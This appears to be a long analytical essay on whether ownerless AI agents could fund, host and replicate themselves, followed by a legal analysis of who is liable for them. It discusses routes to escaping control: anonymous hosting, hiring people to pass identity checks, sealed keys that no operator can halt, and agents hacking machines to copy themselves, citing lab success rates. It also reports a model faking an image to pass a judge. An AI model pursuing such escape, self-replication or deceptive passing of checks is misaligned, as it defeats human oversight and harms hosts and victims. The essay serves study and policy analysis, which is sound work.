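An agent that rents access to a model can be very small. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 essay on the AI Alignment Forum, estimates that the text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes. An agent can copy them to a new server in about a second, and the rest of the program is free to download. But every copy depends on a company that runs the model and can block the copy's access. The agent can switch providers, but this helps only if several have models good enough for long unattended work. According to the essay, only the most sophisticated models were good enough in March, but that was likely to change.

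Nobody can withhold a model from an agent that already has the weights on disk. But open models are weaker than the best closed ones, and most of the evidence on what agents can earn comes from closed models. After two or three years, the agent would also be competing for work against agents with much better models, so it would have to replace its own with a newer one. It could do that as long as developers keep publishing weights, which a small number of companies decide.

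### Computing power

Renting a machine that can run a small open model today costs roughly $720 to $1,440 for a month of 720 hours. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the going rate in May as $1 to $2 an hour for a single A100, a data-centre graphics chip from 2020. The paper's largest open model required two of the newer H100s, which together rented for $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 a month. Renting a closed model by the word isn't obviously cheaper, since the agent sami's allowance of $30 a day comes to $900 a month.

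An agent that worked only two hours a day could rent an A100 GPU for $60 to $120 a month, but another system would have to stay on to start it.

A host can refuse to run an agent but can't stop other hosts from accepting it. The large cloud companies ask for a payment card and usually a name, while decentralized networks and bulletproof hosts ask for less. It is unclear whether these alternatives cost more. Allen and colleagues complain that advocates of decentralized AI have mostly shown that it works and have rarely compared its cost with that of centralized AI.

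The company that issues the agent's money could also freeze it. Several new payment systems let a program pay for web services one request at a time, and Allen and colleagues find that the money in them is overwhelmingly *stablecoins*, digital tokens pegged to the dollar. Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest, can freeze them, as Circle did after the sanctions on Tornado Cash. An agent could instead hold ether, which no company can freeze, but its rent would be fixed in dollars and its savings might lose half their value in a few months.

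### What sealed hardware depends on

A TEE, the sealed part of a processor, replaces trust in the machine's owner with trust in the chip's manufacturer, which stays involved long after selling the chip.

The chip signs each attestation with its own key, but the signature is useful only if the manufacturer vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip with up-to-date internal software. Anyone who checks the attestation relies on the manufacturer's certificates and lists of withdrawn keys. The manufacturer can stop vouching for one chip or a whole generation, and an agent that hands its wallet key only to other attested machines could then no longer move to another machine.

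These services also change for ordinary business reasons. In April 2025 Intel closed the original attestation service for its sealed areas, after giving customers years of notice to move to a newer system. Companies edited their products' code to make the switch. An agent whose code no human can edit would have needed a launcher who foresaw the change, or the ability to rewrite that part of itself. But the rewritten code would have a different fingerprint, so the agent could not get keys from machines that release them only to the old fingerprint.

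Researchers also keep finding flaws in the chips. In 2018 academics extracted secrets from Intel's sealed areas, including the keys behind attestation, and similar attacks have followed almost every year. In October 2025 a university team extracted secrets from current Intel and AMD server chips with less than $1,000 of equipment. The keys they obtained let them forge attestations, which also undermined the proofs from NVIDIA's graphics chips.

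Intel and AMD replied that their designs do not protect against someone with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for a bank that keeps its servers in its own locked building, but an ownerless agent rents machines from strangers, who have physical access and are the people it has to hide its key from. More generally, Allen and colleagues argue that sealed hardware is suitable only where users can make some assumptions about whoever operates it. After a flaw becomes public, the manufacturer usually issues an update, but the machine's owner has to install it. An owner who has noticed that the agent holds a lot of money may choose not to, in order to use the flaw to steal it.

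### Income

In 79 days sami earned $50, or about $19 a month, which would rent an A100 for roughly ten to twenty hours. It spent part of its time on projects with no prospect of payment. These included 45 articles and a publishing platform for AI agents that had attracted two agents, according to samiopenlife.

Qu and colleagues cite a more successful case, an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At that rate it would earn about $860 a month, enough to pay for a machine at the cheaper end of the range. The claim comes from one LinkedIn post about one week, and the agent earned the money through a publishing platform, which could remove its blog posts.

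The best measure of whether agents can do paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good. When Qu and colleagues listed the obstacles to self-funding in April 2026, they cited a best score of 2.5 percent. By July, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, Opus 4.8 was at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 was at 6.3 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Because scores are rising this fast, low scores are weak evidence that agents will never support themselves.

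These scores still don't mean an agent could earn a living. The testers allowed up to $150 of computing per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. If every attempt used its full budget, one acceptable project would cost about $950 with Fable 5 and about $600 with Opus 4.8. The true costs are lower because many attempts finish under budget, and an agent could do better by taking only the kinds of job it is good at. But the testers also supply the client, the brief and a machine with over 30 professional applications, and the agent doesn't have to collect payment.

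An agent on its own would also have trouble telling which of its work was good enough to send, and it would soon lose clients if it sent bad work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and set its standard using older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that humans accepted. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a mess.

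Newer models still fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models that attempted real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, though a customer paying $20 for a logo may accept lower quality.

An ownerless agent would also have to control its spending. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that had to buy data for financial research from their own wallets. When a seller demanded a second payment for data they had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. A human employer might dispute the charge, but blockchain payments are final.

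Agents have so far made more money from cryptocurrency than from work, mostly through meme coins, whose buyers tend to lose money. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports that in the survey of 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects, coin holders lost a total of $191.7 million, while the top 1 percent took 81.4 percent of the gains. Ball expects honest online work to become just as crowded, with agents bidding the price down until it barely covers their computing costs, and he suspects that many will turn to crime.

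A rich launcher can avoid most of this by leaving the agent some money. At $1,440 a month, $100,000 is enough to rent a machine for nearly six years, and the money in the original Spore.fun agent's wallet would have lasted even longer. Such an agent doesn't sustain itself in the sense Qu and colleagues require, but six years is long enough for many purposes. However, the payment may be traceable to the launcher, and the same $100,000 would run ten machines for only about seven months.

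### Accounts that demand proof of identity

A program can create a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone's permission, but almost all the other services that connect an agent to paying customers, such as banks, freelance marketplaces, advertising networks and social media sites, require a phone number, an identity document or a face scan.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem from experience. The researchers ran six agents for about twelve weeks without giving them day-to-day instructions. But humans opened the agents' accounts, because an agent could not obtain an identity or legal standing on its own, so Enterprise DNA is wrong to say that the researchers simply walked away. Even with these accounts, logins failed and platforms blocked the agents' attempts to make money. When the researchers mapped the memory of the agent sami, one cluster was labelled "Monetization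 Dead Ends".

The launcher could open the accounts before leaving. This would leave evidence for investigators, and it would work only until a company asked for the documents again, as banks and marketplaces do when they see unusual activity. The agent could also pay a person to pass the checks. Qu and colleagues point to websites where agents already hire people for tasks in the physical world. But the agent would still depend on someone who could refuse, and who could also keep the money or talk to the police.

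An agent might instead use only cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues note that financial regulation has mostly applied where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that never makes that exchange avoids those checks, but it also gives up most of the world's customers. Of the five needs, identity is probably where companies have the most power to refuse an agent today, and better models alone will not give an agent identity documents such as a passport.

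### Repair

Qu and colleagues regard reliability over long periods as a central technical obstacle. An agent's later steps build on its earlier ones, so a small mistake may become a large one within days. They also doubt that agents can safely improve themselves. In their scheme, an agent monitors its own results, proposes a change, tests it, installs it and restores the old version if results get worse, but in practice an update often breaks something that used to work.

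In OpenLife, for example, a timer at first woke the agent sami every five minutes, including dozens of times a night. Each waking cost a few cents, and sami spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. This fault could have bankrupted sami, which survived because someone was watching. Masumori and colleagues lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. They also repaired failures, made changes that the agents asked for, and ran a seventh agent to apply changes to the others' code under human oversight.

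If an agent runs its own model, no company can deny it the ability to repair itself. But launchers who give up control can no longer step in to fix faults, and the software around the agent keeps changing even if the agent does not. If each day brought a 1 percent chance of a fault the agent couldn't fix, it would have a 26 percent chance of failing within thirty days, even if no authority tried to stop it.

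Ari Juels, who edited the IC3 survey with Giulia Fanti, described AI as a "soft" technology that no one fully understands. The CRYPTO group (2026) at the University of Bern quotes him comparing naively combining AI and crypto to "soldering Jell-O".

### When a line of copies grows or dies out

The standard answer to all these dangers is for the agent to keep several copies of itself, since any one may fail. The agent then survives as long as new copies replace those that fail.

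Let *h* be the chance that a copy is lost in a given month, whatever the cause, and let *b* be the number of new copies that each existing copy pays for in a month. A copy lasts 1/*h* months on average and funds *b* new ones in each of them, so over its life it leaves

b / h

successors. If *h* is 0.2, a copy lasts five months on average. With *b* at 0.1 it leaves 0.5 successors, so each generation is half the size of the one before and the line dies out. With *b* at 0.3 it leaves 1.5 and the line grows. The dividing value is 1, which is the condition that Qu and colleagues express as copies starting faster than others take them down.

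Suppose a new copy needs one month's rent before it can start, and a fifth of the copies disappear each month. To keep the number of copies steady, each copy has to earn its own rent plus another fifth of that amount every month.

| Machine | Price per hour | Rent per month | Income each copy needs for b = h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 | $1 | $720 | $864 |
| One A100 | $2 | $1,440 | $1,728 |
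| Two H100s | $5 | $3,600 | $4,320 |
| Two H100s | $8 | $5,760 | $6,912 |

These figures leave out storage, fees and wasted work, yet even the smallest is about 45 times sami's $19 a month. Among the agents with published accounts, none that relies on honest work earns enough to replace itself.

A line can also die out even when copies start faster, on average, than they disappear. If copies start and disappear at random at the rates above, with *b* at 0.3 and *h* at 0.2, a line that begins with a single copy has a two-thirds chance of dying out, because the first copy or two may be lost before they have paid for any others. If the launcher has enough money to start with ten copies, each on its own machine, the chance falls to less than 2 percent.

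The formula assumes that copies fail independently, but they often won't, because they share a model, a payment system and the same weaknesses. Whatever stops one may stop most of them at once. In the growing example, the line roughly triples in a year, but a single event that removed four-fifths of the copies during that year would leave the line smaller at the end than at the start. Growth also lowers *b*, because more copies compete for the same customers, and raises *h*, because more copies attract more attention.

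However, the average across many agents can be low even when a few of them thrive. Suppose that 95 of 100 slightly different agents leave 0.5 successors each and the other five leave 1.5. The average is 0.55, yet after a few years nearly all the surviving copies would descend from those five. *Personality self-replicators* raises this concern because an agent's defining text files are easy to alter, and a version that spreads well will soon outnumber the rest. A long list of bankrupt agents is therefore weaker evidence against the fifth premise than it appears.

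### Tests of self-replication

In 2025 the standard test of self-replication was RepliBench, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It tested the skills involved separately, in simplified simulations, and never required a model to carry out the whole process. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that, that autumn, the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and stay there. Relying on RepliBench, Allen and colleagues write that copying to outside machines "remains out of reach" and that identity checks are a particular difficulty.

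Air and colleagues, of the research group Palisade, had already reported a test of the whole sequence in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a second, deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of a model there, without human help. Leaving out the runs in which the model refused, the success rates were:

| Model | Released or type | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
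| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open weights | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | 33% |

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received one instruction on a machine in Canada. In under three hours it copied itself to three others, in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy setting up the next.

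The 81 percent figure needs careful reading because the Claude and GPT models installed the larger Qwen model instead of copying themselves. They can't copy their own weights, which their developers keep private. The second generation would therefore have had Qwen's abilities, and Qwen succeeded 19 percent of the time at the first stage and 9 and 6 percent at the next two. The open models' figures are the relevant ones for an ownerless agent, and they are rising too.

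Air and colleagues acknowledge that they made the test easy. Each machine had one simple weakness and no defences, and the agent knew where to find it. Each also had a graphics chip large enough for the model, which few computers on the internet have. They think finding suitable machines would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The agent also faced no identity checks, because it took over machines without signing up for them, so the test doesn't show that an agent could move between hosts by renting them.

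A copy of the agent on a stolen machine pays no rent, so its income hardly matters. Its survival depends on finding a new machine before the owner of the current one notices. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If owners found copies at a steady rate with that median, a copy would last about two weeks on average, which is ample time to make another if a machine was available. An owner might well notice sooner if someone else was using an expensive graphics chip. Still, for a launcher who doesn't mind committing crimes, the supply of badly protected machines is a more serious limit than money.

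### The replies to sceptics

Qu and colleagues accept that self-funding is too hard for agents at present, which helps to explain why no fully sovereign agent exists. But they argue that an agent needs only one profitable niche, or a few good weeks between long quiet spells, and that falling costs will make more niches profitable. The rise in the Remote Labor Index supports their view that self-funding is getting easier. Their claim that an agent could survive long quiet spells is harder to defend, because the agent would need either savings to keep running or, if it shut down to save rent, another program on another machine to restart it.

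They answer the objection that profit-seeking developers won't want an uncontrollable agent by arguing that platforms threaten an agent's income more than disobedience does. An agent that depends on no single platform keeps running when one suspends its account, so independence could be profitable. This is a good argument for spreading an agent over several hosts, but a weaker one for giving up the off switch, since the developer loses nothing by keeping it.

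Another objection is that cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent such agents. Qu and colleagues say that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", since an agent can spread itself over several providers and countries. *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, which covers the design of a single blockchain agent, gives this view some support. If the agent earns its own income, its funder loses power over it. Sealing its keys removes its operator's power, and a committee can replace the one person who supplies it with outside data. Each change looks modest, but together they leave no single operator able to halt the agent, and copying would multiply agents built this way. The paper therefore requires that a vote be able to pause the agent before either income or copying is added. It also notes that the copies would still depend on the same blockchain.

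Qu and colleagues add that even a few such agents could matter a great deal, as early computer viruses did. They may be right, and that gives governments a reason to prepare. But it is less encouraging for a launcher, who needs one particular agent to last. If one released agent in a hundred finds a niche and survives, Qu and colleagues are right that sovereign agents exist, but the other 99 launchers have paid for agents that stopped running when the money ran out.

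## Who is liable for an agent that no one owns

The first premise of the strategy is that legal responsibility requires a person, so an agent without an owner leaves nobody to sue or prosecute. Suppose such an agent cheats a retired teacher out of $40,000. She can get the money back only if someone is legally liable, she or the police can find that person, and that person can pay. Whoever launched the agent may hide well enough to avoid repaying her even if the law is entirely on her side, but that problem falls under the second premise. The first premise is true only if a launcher whose identity is known would still win in court.

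A person who releases an agent that no one owns would probably still be liable for many kinds of harm it causes. Courts often don't need to know who owns the thing that did the damage. They ask what the defendant did, how carefully and with what intention, and they can ask this about the decision to release the agent.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the early internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Morris released his from a machine at MIT to hide where it came from. According to Harvard Law School's *We don’t know what the risks are*, it infected an estimated 10 percent of the computers then connected, and Morris later told prosecutors that he had meant only to probe the network's security.

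Morris had tried to limit the worm's spread. Before it copied itself to a machine, it checked whether the machine already had a copy. Administrators could have kept it out by faking a positive result, so Morris programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that result. He badly underestimated how often the copies would check, and computers across the country filled up with them and stopped working. When he saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

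A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991. At the time, the act punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby caused at least $1,000 of loss. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. The court held that they had to prove only that he meant to enter computers he had no right to enter. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

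Morris was convicted even though he could not stop the worm, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he owned it. But he had written the worm to break into other people's computers. Someone who tells an agent to earn money, and learns a year later that it broke into a bank, may never have intended a break-in.

### What a launcher has to have intended

Congress has rewritten the act since then, but it kept the split between access and damage. One offence now covers people who deliberately cause damage by sending out code. Two others cover people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and then damage it, either recklessly or without any fault as to the damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggest that the recklessness offence could apply to a company that disables a model's safeguards and leaves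 it a route to the internet. They cite Morris's case and one in which a remote software update from Porsche caused unintended damage. In both cases, the defendant meant to access the computers but not to damage them. The statute requires recklessness only about the damage, and the access must still be intentional, so the offence doesn't apply if nobody intended to break in.

This is why lawyers disagree about this year's escapes from AI laboratories. Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them for the trade publication CyberScoop in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the present act. The department's guidance requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, replied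 that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. His point is a stronger argument for recklessness than for knowledge, because a person can know that agents sometimes hack without knowing that a particular agent is about to.

If the guidance governs, a launcher who detaches from an agent gains some protection from liability, because a person who isn't watching doesn't know what the agent is breaking into. But American courts treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge, so defendants can't plead ignorance if they believed something was very probably true and took deliberate steps not to find out. Johnson also notes that when software acts on behalf of criminals, the people who intended to profit could face charges. A launcher who wanted the agent to steal therefore gains little by leaving. Liability is in doubt when someone gave the agent a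 lawful or vague goal and then walked away.

In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states became the first appeals court to consider AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It threw out an order that had kept Perplexity's AI assistant off Amazon's website. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that the act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that the assistant is a tool, so the one who gains access is the customer who directs it from their own browser. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) argues that some person is always doing the accessing and that the challenge is to work out which.

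The ruling makes it harder to shift blame onto an agent, but it doesn't identify the person responsible for an ownerless one. Perplexity's customer was giving instructions at the time and using their own computer, whereas someone who launches an agent and then leaves it does neither. The judges also wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

Congress may settle the question through a bill, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, that would make operators and developers of agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would face both for leaving out reasonable safeguards when it knew, or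 should have known, that the agent could hack. Much would depend on whether courts count someone who launched an agent and then abandoned it as its "operator". Launching an agent is deployment, however, and Hawley said before the bill came out that it would make users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Two further proposals concern lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims over them, according to Hawley's office. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers, and would require foreign providers to register an agent (here, a person or company who can receive legal papers). A foreign launcher who wants to stay hidden will not register.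 Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That might let the teacher sue the developer when the launcher can't be found, though the developer isn't the person who chose to release the agent.

### Carelessness

A civil claim for *negligence* doesn't require any intention to do harm. The victim has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused a kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. American judges sometimes express the second step as a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

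B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose that keeping a working off switch would cost a launcher $500 a year and would prevent a 1 percent annual chance of $1 million in damage. The expected loss is then $10,000 a year, twenty times the cost of the switch. Most people accused of negligence failed to spend money on a precaution. The launcher of an ownerless agent went to some trouble to remove one that came free.

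The launcher could reply that an off switch has its own risks, since a thief or a hostile government might seize it. A jury might accept that argument for an agent that publishes banned news in a dictatorship, but it is a weak defense for an agent that trades cryptocurrency.

Repeated accidents also make harm easier to foresee. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, who compares the AI companies to a tiger owner who doesn't lock the cage. The owner may not have wanted the tiger to bite anyone, but knew that it could. Someone who launches an ownerless agent goes further, by releasing it on purpose and giving up the means to stop it.

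The launcher might also argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between the launch and the harm. Courts sometimes excuse a defendant when someone else's unforeseeable act came between the defendant's conduct and the harm, but rarely when the risk of that act is what made the conduct careless. In California, a law in force since January, which Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) mentions, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability in other ways, and those defences get stronger as more time passes after the launch. If the agent has rewritten itself for eight years and a later descendant defrauds somebody in a way nobody imagined at the launch, a court might well decide that the launch was too remote a cause.

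The teacher faces a greater difficulty because she has lost only money. Courts in England and most American states generally don't let people recover purely financial losses from a stranger through negligence, partly because one careless act could then lead to a huge number of claims. She could sue for fraud, but she would normally have to show that the launcher intended the deception or was reckless about it. A hospital would have a much easier case if the same agent had wrecked its equipment.

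### Dangerous things that get loose

For some activities, taking care is no defence. In 1868 England's highest court held a mill owner liable for flooding a neighbour's mine from his new reservoir, although he had not been careless himself. The judges said that people who bring something onto their land that is likely to cause harm if it escapes keep it there at their own risk. American courts developed this into *strict liability*, or liability without fault, for *abnormally dangerous activities*. An activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example.

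In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He expects victims to have to prove negligence instead, which is harder while nobody agrees on what reasonable AI safety involves. Calo's reasoning applies less well to an agent that nobody can stop, because such an agent is neither in common use nor obviously useful. But a judge would still want evidence that the agent threatens people or property, and an agent that only writes blog posts doesn't threaten either.

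Animals are a closer comparison, because they move about and act for themselves. In 1898 a New York court considered the case of a sea lion that had escaped from its owner and was caught two weeks later by a fisherman off New Jersey. The court let the fisherman keep it, ruling that an escaped wild animal that is free again belongs to nobody. But if a tiger escapes and mauls a passer-by, its keeper is liable for the injury, even though he no longer had the tiger when it attacked.

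American courts have made an exception to a keeper's liability for a native animal that has returned to its natural state, since a fox that somebody once kept is no more dangerous than any other fox. That reasoning doesn't extend to an agent, which has no natural state to return to. Under Britain's Animals Act of 1971, a person who stops owning or possessing an animal remains its legal keeper until somebody else becomes one. A legislature could adopt the same rule for agents to prevent people from avoiding liability by leaving them without an owner.

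People can also remain liable for dangerous objects they abandon. In 1961 a barge carrying about 1,000 tons of liquid chlorine sank in the Mississippi. Its owner tried to raise it, then told the government that it was abandoning the wreck. The government feared that the chlorine would escape, so it recovered the barge for about $3 million and billed the owner. The company argued that once it had given up the barge, the government could claim only the barge and its cargo. In *Wyandotte Transportation Co. v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that a company that had negligently sunk a vessel could not escape the cost by abandoning it. Similarly, under American toxic waste law, whoever owned or ran a site when the waste went into the ground may have to pay for the cleanup, even after selling the land.

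None of these cases concerns software, and a judge could distinguish any of them. Still, they give little support to the idea that giving something up ends responsibility for it. American courts also increasingly accept that someone who creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it later, even if they created it innocently. Someone who launched an agent and destroyed the keys to it can't do that, and would have to explain why. The Dutch judges who convicted one of Tornado Cash's developers had no sympathy for a defendant who had designed the system so that he couldn't intervene.

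### Ooki DAO

In one case, founders gave up control of a system, saying they wanted to put it out of regulators' reach. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran bZeroX, which operated a platform on Ethereum where people could bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company did not register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, or check its customers' identities, though businesses that offer such trades to the American public must do both.

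In August 2021 the founders handed control of the platform to the token holders of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later renamed Ooki DAO. According to the CFTC's complaint, Kistner told the community on a call before the handover that when regulators asked the founders to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC announced a settlement in which Bean, Kistner and their company agreed to pay $250,000, covering the periods both before and after the handover. The regulator treated the DAO as an *unincorporated association*, a legal category for groups of people who act together without forming a company, and held that members of a for-profit association are personally liable for its debts. It counted anyone who had voted with their tokens as a member. The founders had voted, so they were liable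 for the DAO even after handing it over.

Summer Mersinger, one of the five commissioners, dissented. She objected that a person who had voted once on a harmless proposal would be liable for everything the DAO did, while a large holder who never voted would not. Her objection suggests that the rule gives people an odd incentive to take no part in governing the system they profit from.

The CFTC sued the DAO itself on the same day. The DAO had no address, so the CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Several cryptocurrency groups intervened to argue that software cannot be a defendant and that this was not a valid way to serve a lawsuit. Judge William Orrick ruled that the defendant was the group of token holders, not the software, and that the group had clearly received the papers because its members were discussing them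 in the forum. The CFTC also served Bean and Kistner as known token holders.

Nobody defended the DAO in court, so Orrick entered a default judgment in June 2023. He held that the DAO was a "person" under derivatives law, fined it $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website offline. The judgment is a weaker precedent than the CFTC's announcement suggested, because no one argued the other side at that stage and no higher court has reviewed it. But in a separate case in March 2023, a San Diego judge allowed people who lost money in a hack of the platform to sue its token holders as business partners, each of whom might owe the full amount.

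Kistner's remark should most worry anyone launching an ownerless agent, because it gave the CFTC evidence, in a founder's own words, that the handover was meant to defeat the law. Anyone who announces that they are releasing an agent so that nobody will be liable has supplied the same evidence. Unlike Ooki DAO, an ownerless agent has no voters, who would be the easy defendants, so the person who launched it is the one left to sue.

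### When the manufacturer is missing

The European Union has the most detailed rules for a defendant whom nobody can find. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and is the first version to expressly count software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if there is neither, from the company that stored and shipped the product.

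If she can't identify any of these, she can ask a distributor to name one of them or the distributor's own supplier. A distributor that doesn't answer within a month becomes liable. The same applies to an online marketplace that led customers to think it was the seller.

These rules work well for an exploding phone charger from a company that has vanished. But they assume that the product went through several businesses before reaching a customer. An agent launched on a rented machine has no importer or distributor, and the machine's owner rents out computing power without supplying the agent to anyone. The directive allows member states to pay victims who have no one to claim against from a compensation fund, but doesn't require them to set one up.

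It also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Lawmakers wanted to protect volunteers, and the exemption fits a person who publishes an agent's code as art and takes nothing for it. But charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data in return, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. Someone who launches an agent and takes a share of its income would therefore have trouble claiming to be a volunteer.

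Even a launcher within the directive's scope would owe the teacher nothing under it, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Claims also normally expire ten years after the product came onto the market, so an agent could still be running after liability under the directive had ended, unless somebody had substantially modified it in the meantime. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for a second directive, which was meant to help victims of AI prove negligence. Negligence claims therefore remain subject to each country's own law.

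### Finding an owner for an ownerless agent

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, proposes giving an agent a new owner when its launcher is missing. His main concern is tax. He imagines a program that prepares tax returns and belongs to nobody. It pays no tax on its income, so it can undercut an identical program whose owner does, and over time the ownerless version takes the market. The economist Tyler Cowen had raised a similar worry about agents created by other agents, which he suggested no one would own. Fagan thinks existing property law can assign them an owner.

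Fagan relies on two old doctrines. *Accession* gives a new thing to whoever owns the thing it is closely connected to, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. *First possession* gives an unowned thing, such as a wild elk, to whoever takes control of it first. While an agent is traceable, accession points to its creator as the owner. Accession would also give a company any business its agent had secretly set up, because the business would not exist without the agent and the company would invest less in agents if it couldn't keep what they produced. Fagan adds that a court could also hold the company strictly liable for harm the agent causes.

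An agent may become untraceable because its owner lost it, like a pet without a tag, or because another agent created it without a label. Its creator may also hide the connection deliberately, to avoid tax or paying for the agent's accidents. In the scheme Fagan describes, the agent appears to be an independent contractor but does the creator's work, takes the blame for any accident and secretly passes its earnings to the creator. There is no longer a reason to protect the creator's incentive to build such agents. The law should give the agent to a traceable party who can bear the liability and pay the tax.

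If an agent sits on a private server that only one firm uses, Fagan would make that firm its owner. If it sits in a large commercial cloud, he prefers to give ownership to the first person who gets decrypted access. He argues that a cloud provider such as Amazon did nothing to attract the agent and has no more reason than anyone else to look after it. He also rejects making the government the default owner, because it would control nothing until someone had secured the agent and, with no competitors, would be in no hurry. For harmful agents that nobody wants, a government or charity could offer a bounty to whoever captures or eliminates them first.

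The scheme depends on somebody accepting the role. A hunter will compare what there is to gain with what it costs, and capture is worthwhile only if

V + R > C + D

where V is the value of the agent and its wallet, R the reward, C the cost of capture and D the debts that come with ownership. The original Spore.fun agent had $114,072 in its wallet. Suppose that capturing such an agent costs $20,000. If the new owner starts with a clean slate, people will compete for it without any reward. But suppose that it has defrauded people of $500,000 and the new owner must repay them. Then nobody will touch it for less than a reward of about $406,000. A legislature can make ownership attractive or make it useful to past victims, and would find it hard to do both. Most of the agents with published accounts have too little in their wallets for the question to arise.

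Breaking into an agent may also be a crime under the act used to convict Morris. Fagan acknowledges this in a footnote and says that the law could change. The change would need careful drafting, because hunters allowed to break into ownerless agents would sometimes break into agents that have owners. A bounty would also tempt people to release a harmful agent anonymously, keep a copy of its key, and collect the reward for catching it.

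The owners of the machines that run the agent are best placed to win Fagan's race. They have the kind of physical access that researchers used last year to extract secrets from sealed processors. They could also unplug the agent, and Fagan accepts that it is more reasonable to hold responsible a host who can easily quarantine or eliminate a malicious agent. If the law made hosts the agent's owners, most would presumably switch it off at the first sign of trouble. That would help victims, but it would give hosts a reason to inspect everything their customers run, and the agent might already have a copy on another machine, whose owner could be anonymous too.

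### A gap in the law or in enforcement

Some scholars think it can be hard to assign responsibility even when there is someone to sue. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. A manufacturer is normally to blame for a defective machine because it controls what the machine does. If nobody can predict or control the machine's behaviour, he wrote, blaming the manufacturer is unfair, and society has to ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does.

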